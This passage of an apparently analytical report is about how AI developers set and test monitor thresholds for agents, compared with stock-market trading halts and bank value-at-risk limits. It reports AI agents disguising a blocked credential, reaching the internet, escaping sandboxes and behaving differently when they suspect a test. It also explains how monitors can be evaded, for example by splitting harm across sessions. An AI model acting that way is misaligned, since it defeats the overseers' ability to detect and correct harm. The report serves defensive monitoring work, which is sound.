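A company can also set thresholds according to how much damage an action could do. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10 million daily actions could affect thousands of customers at once. A person could review all of them for $50,000 a day, and the 0.1 percent threshold would apply to the rest. Some security teams already do something similar. One analyst whom Vermeer and colleagues interviewed would accept a 50 percent false-positive rate for a truly malicious threat. In Canale's system, the most severe signals bypass the language model.

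The response to an alarm can also vary. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Holding an AI agent's irreversible action for ten minutes while another model checks it is much less disruptive than stopping the agent, so it justifies a lower threshold.

Separate thresholds work only if the company knows which actions could do serious damage, and a request for a package from OpenAI's internal store probably would not have seemed like one of them.

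## Trading halts and risk limits in finance, reset after each crash

For almost four decades, stock exchanges have set and revised the thresholds for their circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a given percentage in a day. Banks also limit how much their traders may risk. Both have mostly based these numbers on the most recent disaster. AI developers do much the same, but finance has had enough disasters to test how well thresholds chosen this way work.

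### Why exchanges adopted halts after October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Its largest one-day fall since the Second World War had until then been 6.54 percent, in 1955. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, looked for a warning in the record of daily price swings and found none. Prices had become more volatile since about 1983, but they had swung at least as much at times in the 1940s and 1970s.

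Much of the selling was automatic. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall to limit losses, and assumed they would always find buyers. On 19 October, three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold $2.8 billion of stock index futures, which are contracts that rise and fall with the market.

The task force recommended planned halts because a pause would let firms settle their debts and check that everyone was solvent, give buyers time to notice low prices, and make it harder for investors to believe they could sell huge amounts at any moment. The main objection was that a halt traps people who want to sell. The task force replied that violent markets stop anyway. In 1987 order systems clogged, communications jammed and some dealers stopped responding, so investors were trapped and there was no plan for reopening.

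### What each revision fixed and the next event exposed

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988 and have changed the trigger levels several times since. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a panel of exchanges with advisers from trading firms, traces the changes.

| Rules from | Falls that halt trading | Problem the change addressed | Problem that appeared next |
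|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12% and 19%) | No planned halts in 1987 | A rising index made the same number of points a smaller fall |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | Levels that had become too low | The market closed early in October 1997 after a fall of 7.2% |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Fixed points and low levels | No halt in the crash of May 2010 |
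| 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | High levels and early cut-off times | An index based partly on old prices in August 2015 |

The halts of 27 October 1997 were the first under any of these rules. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 4.54 percent. The Dow had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, but prices kept falling, and the market closed for the day at 3:30 when the Dow reached the second level. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, concluded that the levels were much too low. Some observers also thought that setting the two levels so close together had encouraged people to sell after the first halt.

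The higher levels set in 1998 were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, describes a fall of more than 5 percent within minutes, on top of the day's earlier losses. The Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest and then rebounded. A lower threshold alone would not have stopped trading, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began just after that.

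The worst damage also did not show up in an average. About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 p.m. price, but some of the others traded for as little as a penny.

One automatic stop did operate that afternoon. The Chicago exchange CME runs a program that checks whether the latest trade in a futures contract would set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. At 2:45:28 p.m. it paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But because the program checks for cascades, which make crashes worse, it could act even though prices hadn't fallen far enough to trigger the market-wide rule.

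Following the flash crash, exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares for five minutes after sharp price moves. These pauses came only after a trade at an extreme price, so mistaken trades could trigger them. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a new system from April 2013 instead prevented trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band usually extended 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below that average. If the price did not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share paused for five minutes.

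The SEC also approved the new market-wide levels, based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close now halts trading for 15 minutes if it occurs before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2012), describes a warning from CME's parent company that, with both systems operating, the index's true value would be hard to know if shares stopped and restarted at different times. A securities industry association proposed an additional trigger that would halt the whole market once enough large shares had stopped. The New York Stock Exchange's owner thought it was too early to choose a number for that trigger and wanted to collect data first. The SEC approved the rules without it.

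A similar problem arose on 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary of that morning. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8 percent within five minutes of the opening, but the published index never fell more than 5.2 percent, so it did not trigger the 7 percent trading halt. The index used each share's price on its main exchange, and by 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. If half of an index by value falls 8 percent and the other half keeps its old prices, the index falls only 4 percent.

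Trading in individual securities, meanwhile, was halted 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold baskets of other securities. The funds' prices fell rapidly while many of the shares they held were not trading. Delays meant to protect individual shares therefore helped to hide the market-wide fall and destabilise the funds.

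The new level first triggered market-wide halts in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The MWCB Working Group found that all of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly and that price swings settled after trading resumed. If prices had otherwise moved the same way, a first level of 10 percent would have triggered a halt only on 16 March. The group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but this is less certain because nobody can observe the same days without halts and the exchanges were assessing their own rules.

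In March 2020, the trading controls for stocks and futures did not match. S&P 500 futures reached their overnight limit of 5 percent before three of the four stock market halts, so the futures price could not show how much further the market was likely to fall. CME later raised that limit to 7 percent. Its staff also had to stop futures trading by hand after a conference call, which took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

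### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can change the behaviour it measures. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell while they still can, and their selling may cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is a Chinese rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index reached both levels on 4 January 2016, the rule's first trading day. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, with only about two minutes of trading between them. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and its spokesman blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt.

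The American halts of October 1997 had already shown the danger of putting a short halt close to one that ends the day. But China's experience doesn't prove that the halts caused the selling. Investors were also worried about the economy, a weakening currency and a ban on share sales by large shareholders that was about to end. Chinese shares fell much further that month after the regulator suspended the rule.

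*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and co-authors, models the same market with and without a breaker. According to MIT Sloan's description, the breaker generally lowers prices in the model. This makes the effect plausible in theory, but its size in a real market depends on how traders behave.

The American data from March 2020 suggest the opposite. The MWCB Working Group noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and then rebounded before reaching 7 percent. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13 percent. This is weak evidence about the 7 percent level, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left traders little time to rush to sell beforehand.

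The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, tested the effect more directly with detailed records of trades and quotes, and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

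The magnet effect may depend on how the halts are designed. A 15-minute pause hurts a seller much less than losing the rest of the day, and the American levels are far enough apart that the first halt doesn't make the second seem imminent. The 20 percent level closes the market for the day, but the S&P 500 has not come near it since the rule took effect, so the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect at that level.

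### Value at risk after a calm period

Banks have a similar problem when they limit their traders' positions. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1 percent. A simple way to calculate it is to apply a window of past daily returns to today's portfolio and read off a percentile of the resulting losses. In a window of 500 days, 1 percent is five days, so the value at risk is the sixth-largest loss.

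| | Calm window | Turbulent window |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest daily losses | 1.6%, 1.4%, 1.3%, 1.2%, 1.1% | 9.0%, 7.0%, 6.5%, 6.0%, 5.5% |
| Value at risk (sixth-largest loss) | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Largest position if value at risk may not exceed $10 million | $1 billion | $200 million |

After a calm period, the bank's traders can hold $1 billion, so they can lose $50 million on a day when prices fall 5 percent. Once six such days enter the window, the value at risk reaches 5 percent and the traders have to sell about four-fifths of their position. If many banks do this at once, their sales push prices down further. Two years later the bad days leave the window and the limit loosens again, even if the market is no safer.

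In August 2007, after years of calm markets, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, even one loss of 8 standard deviations would be expected less than once in the age of the universe. An error in the model is a much more likely explanation than such a run of bad luck.

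UBS, a Swiss bank, lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. It later told shareholders that it had based its risk measures on five years of data from a period of growth. Many mortgage securities were also too new to have been through a nationwide fall in house prices. By October 2008 the International Monetary Fund expected losses on American loans and related securities to reach about $1.4 trillion.

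The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2009 by adding stressed value at risk. Banks had to make a second calculation from a 12-month period that would have been especially bad for their current portfolio, such as 2007–2008, and hold capital against both figures. In the example, a second calculation from the turbulent window would still give 5 percent after years of calm. This keeps the last crisis in the calculation during quiet years, but it doesn't prepare a bank for a worse one.

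Value at risk also does not measure the size of losses beyond the percentile. If the loss on the worst day in the calm window had been 20 percent instead of 1.6, the value at risk would still be 1.0 percent. Expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the percentile, would rise from 1.3 to 5.0 percent. In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall in banks' own models for calculating capital. The new measure averages the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes and uses a period of stress chosen from data going back at least to 2007. It still depends on how well the data or a fitted curve represents the tail, so supervisors also use reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work back to possible causes.

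In March 2020, prices again moved more than many banks' models had predicted. Under the rules at the time, repeated errors like this could raise a bank's capital requirement just when markets depended on banks to keep trading. The European Central Bank temporarily eased the requirement that April.

### How far the comparison with AI monitors holds

After each crash, exchanges corrected the threshold that had failed, but the next problem was often somewhere else. In 2010 the first-level halt had a cut-off time, in 2015 the index contained old prices, and in 2020 futures had a different limit. Similarly, in the AI incidents of 2026, gaps in coverage and misleading input did more damage than badly set thresholds. An AI developer that adjusts only the alarm level after an incident is likely to miss such problems.

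A developer that retunes its monitor only on recent traffic may loosen the threshold after a few quiet months, as a bank's limit loosens when bad days drop out of the data window. Keeping the worst past incidents in every tuning set would prevent this, much as stressed value at risk does for banks.

AI agents may also react to a threshold, though not necessarily by acting before it triggers a halt, as traders have reason to do. An agent trying to finish its task has a reason to keep its score below the threshold, so its activity could look safest when it is working hardest to avoid an alarm. OpenAI's long-running model had already disguised a credential after a scanner blocked it.

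The comparison is weaker on measurement. An exchange can directly observe how far prices have fallen, but an AI monitor has to infer harm from an agent's actions and may give a harmful session a low score. Even when the S&P 500 index was wrong in 2015, anyone could compare it with the price of the tracking fund, and the gap lasted only about 12 minutes. Most AI monitors have no such second measurement, so an error can last until somebody discovers the harm.

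Exchanges also have more cases to learn from. The MWCB Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7 percent below the previous close, about one every three or four years. That is enough to estimate how often a 7 percent threshold would halt trading. But the index has fallen 20 percent in a day only once in that time, in October 1987, so exchanges have little more evidence for setting the top threshold than they had when they first adopted halts. AI developers have even less evidence about a catastrophe, because none has happened.

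Mistakes also do less harm in the stock market. The four halts of March 2020 stopped trading for one hour in total. After the flash crash, exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling trades made at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. An AI developer can't cancel the theft of private data or recall a dangerous design that an agent has published, so it may not be able to recover from the kind of failure that exchanges used to set their levels.

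## Testing monitors on failures that have not happened

An AI developer can have an agent misbehave in a copy of its systems and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. An exchange can't test a trading halt this way, because it can't stage a real crash to see how traders react. The developer can also hide test cases among real sessions, ask people to look for ways around the monitor, and read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. These tests reveal different kinds of unseen failure.

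| Test | Too rare for the record | Larger than any on record | New in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated incidents | Yes | Yes | Only kinds that somebody has imagined |
| Variations on real incidents | Yes, as unusual combinations of known conditions | Yes | Rarely |
| Planted cases in live traffic | Yes | No, because they have to be harmless | Only kinds that somebody has imagined |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the red team is inventive |
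| Random audits | No | Only if they are common | Only if they are common |

### Simulated incidents

Before a system is in use, its developer has no real examples of harm to test a monitor on, so it uses a model to generate artificial ones. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful simulated attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A developer that generated the attacks that were easiest to catch could report in good faith that the monitor caught 99.8 percent of them.

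Ten thousand attacks generated in one way give a precise estimate of a monitor's recall on that kind of attack, but little information about its recall on other kinds. Suppose a developer generates attacks in four ways and gets miss rates of 0.2, 1, 4 and 23 percent. The average is about 7 percent, but it predicts the real miss rate only if real failures resemble the four sets in equal numbers, and nobody knows whether they do. The highest of the four rates is more useful for setting a threshold, although real failures could be even harder to catch. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that simulated attacks represent the harm agents would do in practice.

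### Variations on real incidents

A developer can make tests more realistic by taking a recorded incident and changing one thing at a time. Changing the incident's size may be the most useful. People who argue against setting thresholds from past incidents assume that catastrophes look different enough from small failures to score below the threshold. To check this, a developer could take a session in which an agent deleted 1,000 records and simulate it with a million. If the score stays the same or rises, the threshold set on the small incident will also catch the large one.

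The developer should also try spreading the same harm across many sessions. The original session might score 8 out of 10, above the alarm threshold of 7. Twenty sessions that each delete 50 records might each score 4, so together they would delete the same 1,000 records without setting off an alarm.

Variations can also combine conditions that appear only separately in the record. Ten conditions that are each present or absent make 1,024 combinations, too many to test thoroughly if each needs many runs. But software testers have long known that a few well-chosen tests can cover every pair of conditions. For ten conditions, six tests can cover all four combinations of present and absent for each of the 45 pairs. Anthropic's incidents involved one such pair, an impossible task and an open route to the internet. A test of pairs would have included it if both conditions had been on the list.

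### Planted cases in live traffic

A simulation can show that a monitor recognises a failure, but not that the monitor is running where the failure occurs or that anyone will respond. A company can test all of this by making a harmless session look like a real failure and mixing it into ordinary work, without warning the people who handle alarms. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to scans of real bags.

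In July 2026, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that went wrong. Planted cases could have revealed this gap earlier. To find such a gap, a company has to place the cases at random across all its activity, including systems it believes need no monitor. If 10 percent of activity is unmonitored, 30 randomly placed cases have a 96 percent chance of including at least one in the gap. If 0.1 percent is unmonitored, the chance is only 3 percent, and a complete inventory of systems would be a better way to find it.

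Frequent drills can teach responders to assume that a real alarm is a drill. If a company plants 20 cases in a month with one real failure, a responder who assumes that a convincing alarm is a drill will be right 95 percent of the time. The company can reduce this danger by waiting until responders have acted before telling them which alarms were drills.

### Auditing sessions that raised no alarm

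A random audit can find failures that nobody has imagined. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of missed failures is below about 1 in 1,000. An audit of this size would almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs in 1 percent of unflagged sessions, but it has only about a 0.3 percent chance of including one that occurs in one session in a million.

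Even for ordinary failures, the result is less reassuring when expressed as recall. Suppose a company runs 100 million sessions a month and its monitor correctly flags 5,000 failures.

| Sessions audited without finding a failure | Upper bound on missed failures | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 540,000 | About 560 | 90% |

At 20 minutes a session, the smallest of these audits would take 1,000 hours, and the largest would take about 100 people a year. A language model could read the sessions much more cheaply, but it might miss the same failures as the monitor. People also miss rare targets. If the reader catches only 60 percent of the failures in the sample, the bound from 3,000 clean sessions rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. The company can measure the share of failures the reader catches by mixing known failures into the sample.

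Auditors can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose these make up 1 percent of the traffic, or a million sessions. If auditors review 3,000 of them at random and find no failures, the monitor has probably missed no more than about 1,000 failures in that group, so lowering the threshold to include it would add a million alarms and probably catch no more than that many failures. But a new kind of failure may get a very low score, so part of the audit should still sample from all unflagged sessions.

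Anthropic's scan of its own transcripts searched for known signs of trouble. Its first filter excluded about 472 million transcripts, by the figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Checking a random sample of those would have helped to show what the filter missed.

Users' reactions can also point to failures that nobody was looking for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to infer from users' responses whether a model has done something wrong and what it was. This method covers far more sessions than people could read, but it depends on a user noticing the problem, and an agent that works for hours without supervision may give nobody the chance to object.

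### Red-teaming

A red team deliberately looks for ways to defeat a system's defences. METR (2026) reported in March that David Rein, a member of its staff, had spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed some of them. None of the vulnerabilities seriously undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced recorded sessions that contain hidden attacks, which Anthropic can reuse to test later monitors.

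OpenAI allowed a similar exercise that summer, which Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They had three weeks of access to OpenAI's code, its monitors' instructions and about a dozen of its staff. They estimated how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered, and examined whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitors. Rein and Kaufman found a number of new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so their results do not apply to the changes OpenAI made afterwards.

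A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, it may just not have looked hard enough. Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 of these are the same, the capture–recapture estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

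AI models can do some of this work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving the training and evaluation of its frontier models into offline environments and using its strongest models to attack the boundaries. These models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet and left each other messages that summer, so some of these failures were of known kinds but used new routes. A test that replayed only the old routes would have missed the new ones.

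Automated red-teaming can run after every change to the system, which is hard to arrange with human testers. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI is investing in models that continuously probe its boundaries with simulated attacks. But if the attacking model and the monitor come from the same model family, the attacker may not try the attacks that the monitor would miss.

### How OpenAI tests its monitoring

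In March 2026, an OpenAI monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many failures its monitoring missed in varied real traffic, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. Once a monitor scores perfectly, the test also cannot show that a new monitor is better.

By October, OpenAI says, it was testing its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only failures that have already happened. Simulated attacks can include new kinds of failure, though they may be unrealistic. An audit of current traffic can catch a problem missing from both sets of examples if the problem occurs often enough.

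OpenAI's chain of monitors starts with probes that check every token, or piece of text, that a model generates. Next come a reviewing model, automated investigations and finally human responders. Virtualization Review reports that the new system also covers more of the training and other workloads in which models use tools.

When a monitor has several layers, where auditors draw their sample affects which failures they can find. Suppose the probes escalate 1 percent of sessions to the reviewing model. If auditors read only sessions that the reviewing model cleared, they ignore the other 99 percent of the traffic, including everything the probes missed. They might conclude that the reviewing model works well while most failures never reach it.

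In March, OpenAI said that its monitors had uncovered cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, and that it had improved its safeguards as a result. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, with six reports on cases from the previous six months. These findings show that the company's monitoring and investigations are useful, but they don't show how many problems went undetected.

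The October account also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide what they do. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off the monitor, the model may learn to behave well or to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Either way, the monitor raises fewer alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are harmful and the monitor catches 80. After training, it catches 20. There may now be only 25 harmful sessions, with recall unchanged at 80 percent, or there may still be 100, with recall down to 20 percent.

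Auditors can tell these cases apart by reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions. The monitor would have missed 5 harmful sessions in the first case and 80 in the second, so auditors who read 500 unflagged sessions would usually find no failures in the first case and about four in the second. Replaying old incidents might not reveal the difference, because those incidents happened before the model learned to hide.

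### Outside assessments

When a company writes its own tests, it also chooses what to leave out. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside developers and test specific claims about their monitors. These include claims that the monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a model operating inside the company without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The third claim is open to question because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Recall on simulated attacks is evidence about only the second claim.

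In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals about training runs |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
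| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. METR's assessment comes closest to an audit for unseen failures. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for failures that OpenAI's "existing tests and monitors may have missed". It will set its own priorities and have access to the run's monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors.

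OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will say publicly which requests the company refused.

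Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. A new ability, and any new kind of failure that comes with it, will often appear first in an unreleased model. So outsiders could learn that OpenAI's tests work well on released models without learning whether they work on the models most likely to surprise OpenAI.

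### Starting from ruin

Banks use reverse stress tests to look for dangerous events missing from their records. An ordinary stress test starts with an event, such as a recession, and calculates the damage, while a reverse test starts with the bank's failure and looks for events that could cause it. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) recommended reverse tests after the financial crisis. *Reverse Stress Testing* (2011), from Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), requires banks to test their business plans to the point of failure and to consider combinations of events as well as single ones.

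Suppose a bank fails if it loses $6 billion. Each percentage point added to unemployment costs it $0.5 billion, and each 10 percent fall in house prices costs it $1 billion. An ordinary test might assume that unemployment rises by 4 points and house prices fall by 20 percent. The bank loses $4 billion and passes. A reverse test looks for combinations that reach $6 billion:

| Rise in unemployment | Fall in house prices | Loss |
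|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 40% | $6 billion |
| 6 points | 30% | $6 billion |
| 8 points | 20% | $6 billion |

The bank then considers which combination is most plausible and whether something else, such as a large fraud, could cause the same damage. It doesn't have to decide in advance how bad a recession to consider, so it can't pass the test by choosing a mild one.

Supervisors now use reverse stress testing for whole banking systems. New Zealand's central bank made its 2024 solvency test a reverse test (Adams-Kane, 2024, *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing*). The European Central Bank chose geopolitical risk for its 2026 reverse test. The consultancy Zanders argues that the European exercise is valuable because it shows which channels could break a bank's business.

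An AI developer could run a scenario exercise in the same way. The developer might start with the loss of live data and backups at 1,000 customers and work out what would have to happen first.

| Condition for the disaster | What a monitor could observe |
|---|---|
| Agents can delete data at all 1,000 customers | Many deletions across accounts, each of them ordinary on its own |
| The agents can also reach the backups | Access to backups by agents whose tasks do not require it |
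| The deletions finish before anyone stops them | An alarm that comes too late |

The first row shows that a monitor that scores each session separately could miss the whole event. If agents normally delete data for five customers an hour, a monitor that counts deletions across customers would detect a sudden rise to hundreds. The third row shows that the threshold should also depend on how fast the agents act. If they delete data for ten customers a minute, an alarm after the 50th customer, followed by a 30-minute human investigation, would still leave 350 customers without their data. The developer can then simulate the scenario to check whether its monitor behaves as expected.

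The exercise does not measure how likely the disaster is. People still have to act on the results, which TEPCO's managers did not do after the 2008 tsunami calculation.

An exercise that starts from disasters also depends on the participants' imagination, though less than one that starts from causes. A company can be ruined in fewer ways than an agent can misbehave, so a list of disasters can be more complete than a list of methods. But a team in early 2026 that started with "our agents break into another company" would still have had to think of the internal software store as a way out.

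A developer can test how well its teams anticipate the causes of failures. It could describe the system and the outcome of a past incident to people who have not heard about it, and ask them to list possible causes. If teams name the real cause in only three of ten past incidents, the developer should expect their scenarios to miss most future causes too. Even that success rate would be too optimistic if the future system has abilities that the past ones lacked.

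### Models that suspect a test

A simulation is also less informative if the agent detects that it is in one. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied ways to train models not to pursue hidden goals, and found signs that the models had detected they were being tested. The Decoder reports that this cast doubt on the results, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may not behave well elsewhere.

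Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. This problem could grow as models improve. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how well AI oversight would hold up as models become more capable, and how it could get worse.

A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but in the worst case it would never misbehave when it suspected one. Suppose 3,000 test sessions produced no failures, but the model suspected a test in 95 percent of them. In that worst case, only the other 150 sessions would count as evidence, and the upper bound on the model's failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

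Test awareness can distort a monitor's results even when testers ensure there is something to catch by instructing the agent to misbehave. If the agent writes that its surroundings are fake, the monitor may treat a harmful action as permitted, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Mythos 5. The test would then understate the monitor's recall on agents that make no such remark. The monitor is often a language model too, and it may flag an attack more readily if it recognises that the attack is staged. In that case, the test would overstate its recall.

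OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses how models' awareness of testing limits fixed evaluations. The company also uses simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Developers can check how recognisable their simulations are by asking another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones in a mixed set. If it is right 90 percent of the time, an agent or a monitor might be able to do the same. A score near 50 percent would be more encouraging, but a more capable model might still be able to tell the difference.

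## Limits and triggers that need no past incident

Simulations, red teams and audits all aim to make a monitor better at recognising harm, but some safeguards don't depend on recognising it. A company can tighten oversight when a model becomes more capable, or limit what an agent can do, without having seen an example of the failure it fears. Someone still has to choose the limits and the capability level that triggers tighter oversight, and past incidents can influence those choices too.

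### Capability thresholds and the Astra decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards whether or not any harm has occurred. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For cyberattacks, Critical roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction.

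On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Its monitoring had previously concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest. The new monitoring rule depends on what Astra can do, so staff no longer have to guess which uses of it are dangerous.

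OpenAI acted before it had proof, and on 18 August it still described the evidence as preliminary. Expert testers later watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI then concluded that the model had reached Critical. If the company had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have run under the older rules for at least 11 more days.

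The same framework would probably not have prevented the July break-in. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI did not plan to release. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so the research model had not reached the level that requires safeguards during development. OpenAI lowered the trigger after the incident, much as stock exchanges reset their trading halts after a crash. It now requires its new monitoring for any model at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

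A capability threshold can determine where a monitor runs and how strict it is, but a monitor that gives a new kind of failure a low score will still miss it.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks, using version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's.

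Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google's was the ability to help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Testers can compare what a model does in an evaluation fairly directly with Anthropic's threshold. Google's is closer to what matters but harder to measure, because testers also have to estimate who would use the model, what they would attack and how much damage would follow.

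Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "severe", but a smaller developer, Magic, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in what it would cost an expert attacker to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a word like "significantly", though the choice of ten may be just as much a guess.

Crossing a threshold doesn't determine what a company will do, either. A few days before OpenAI described its slowdown that August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

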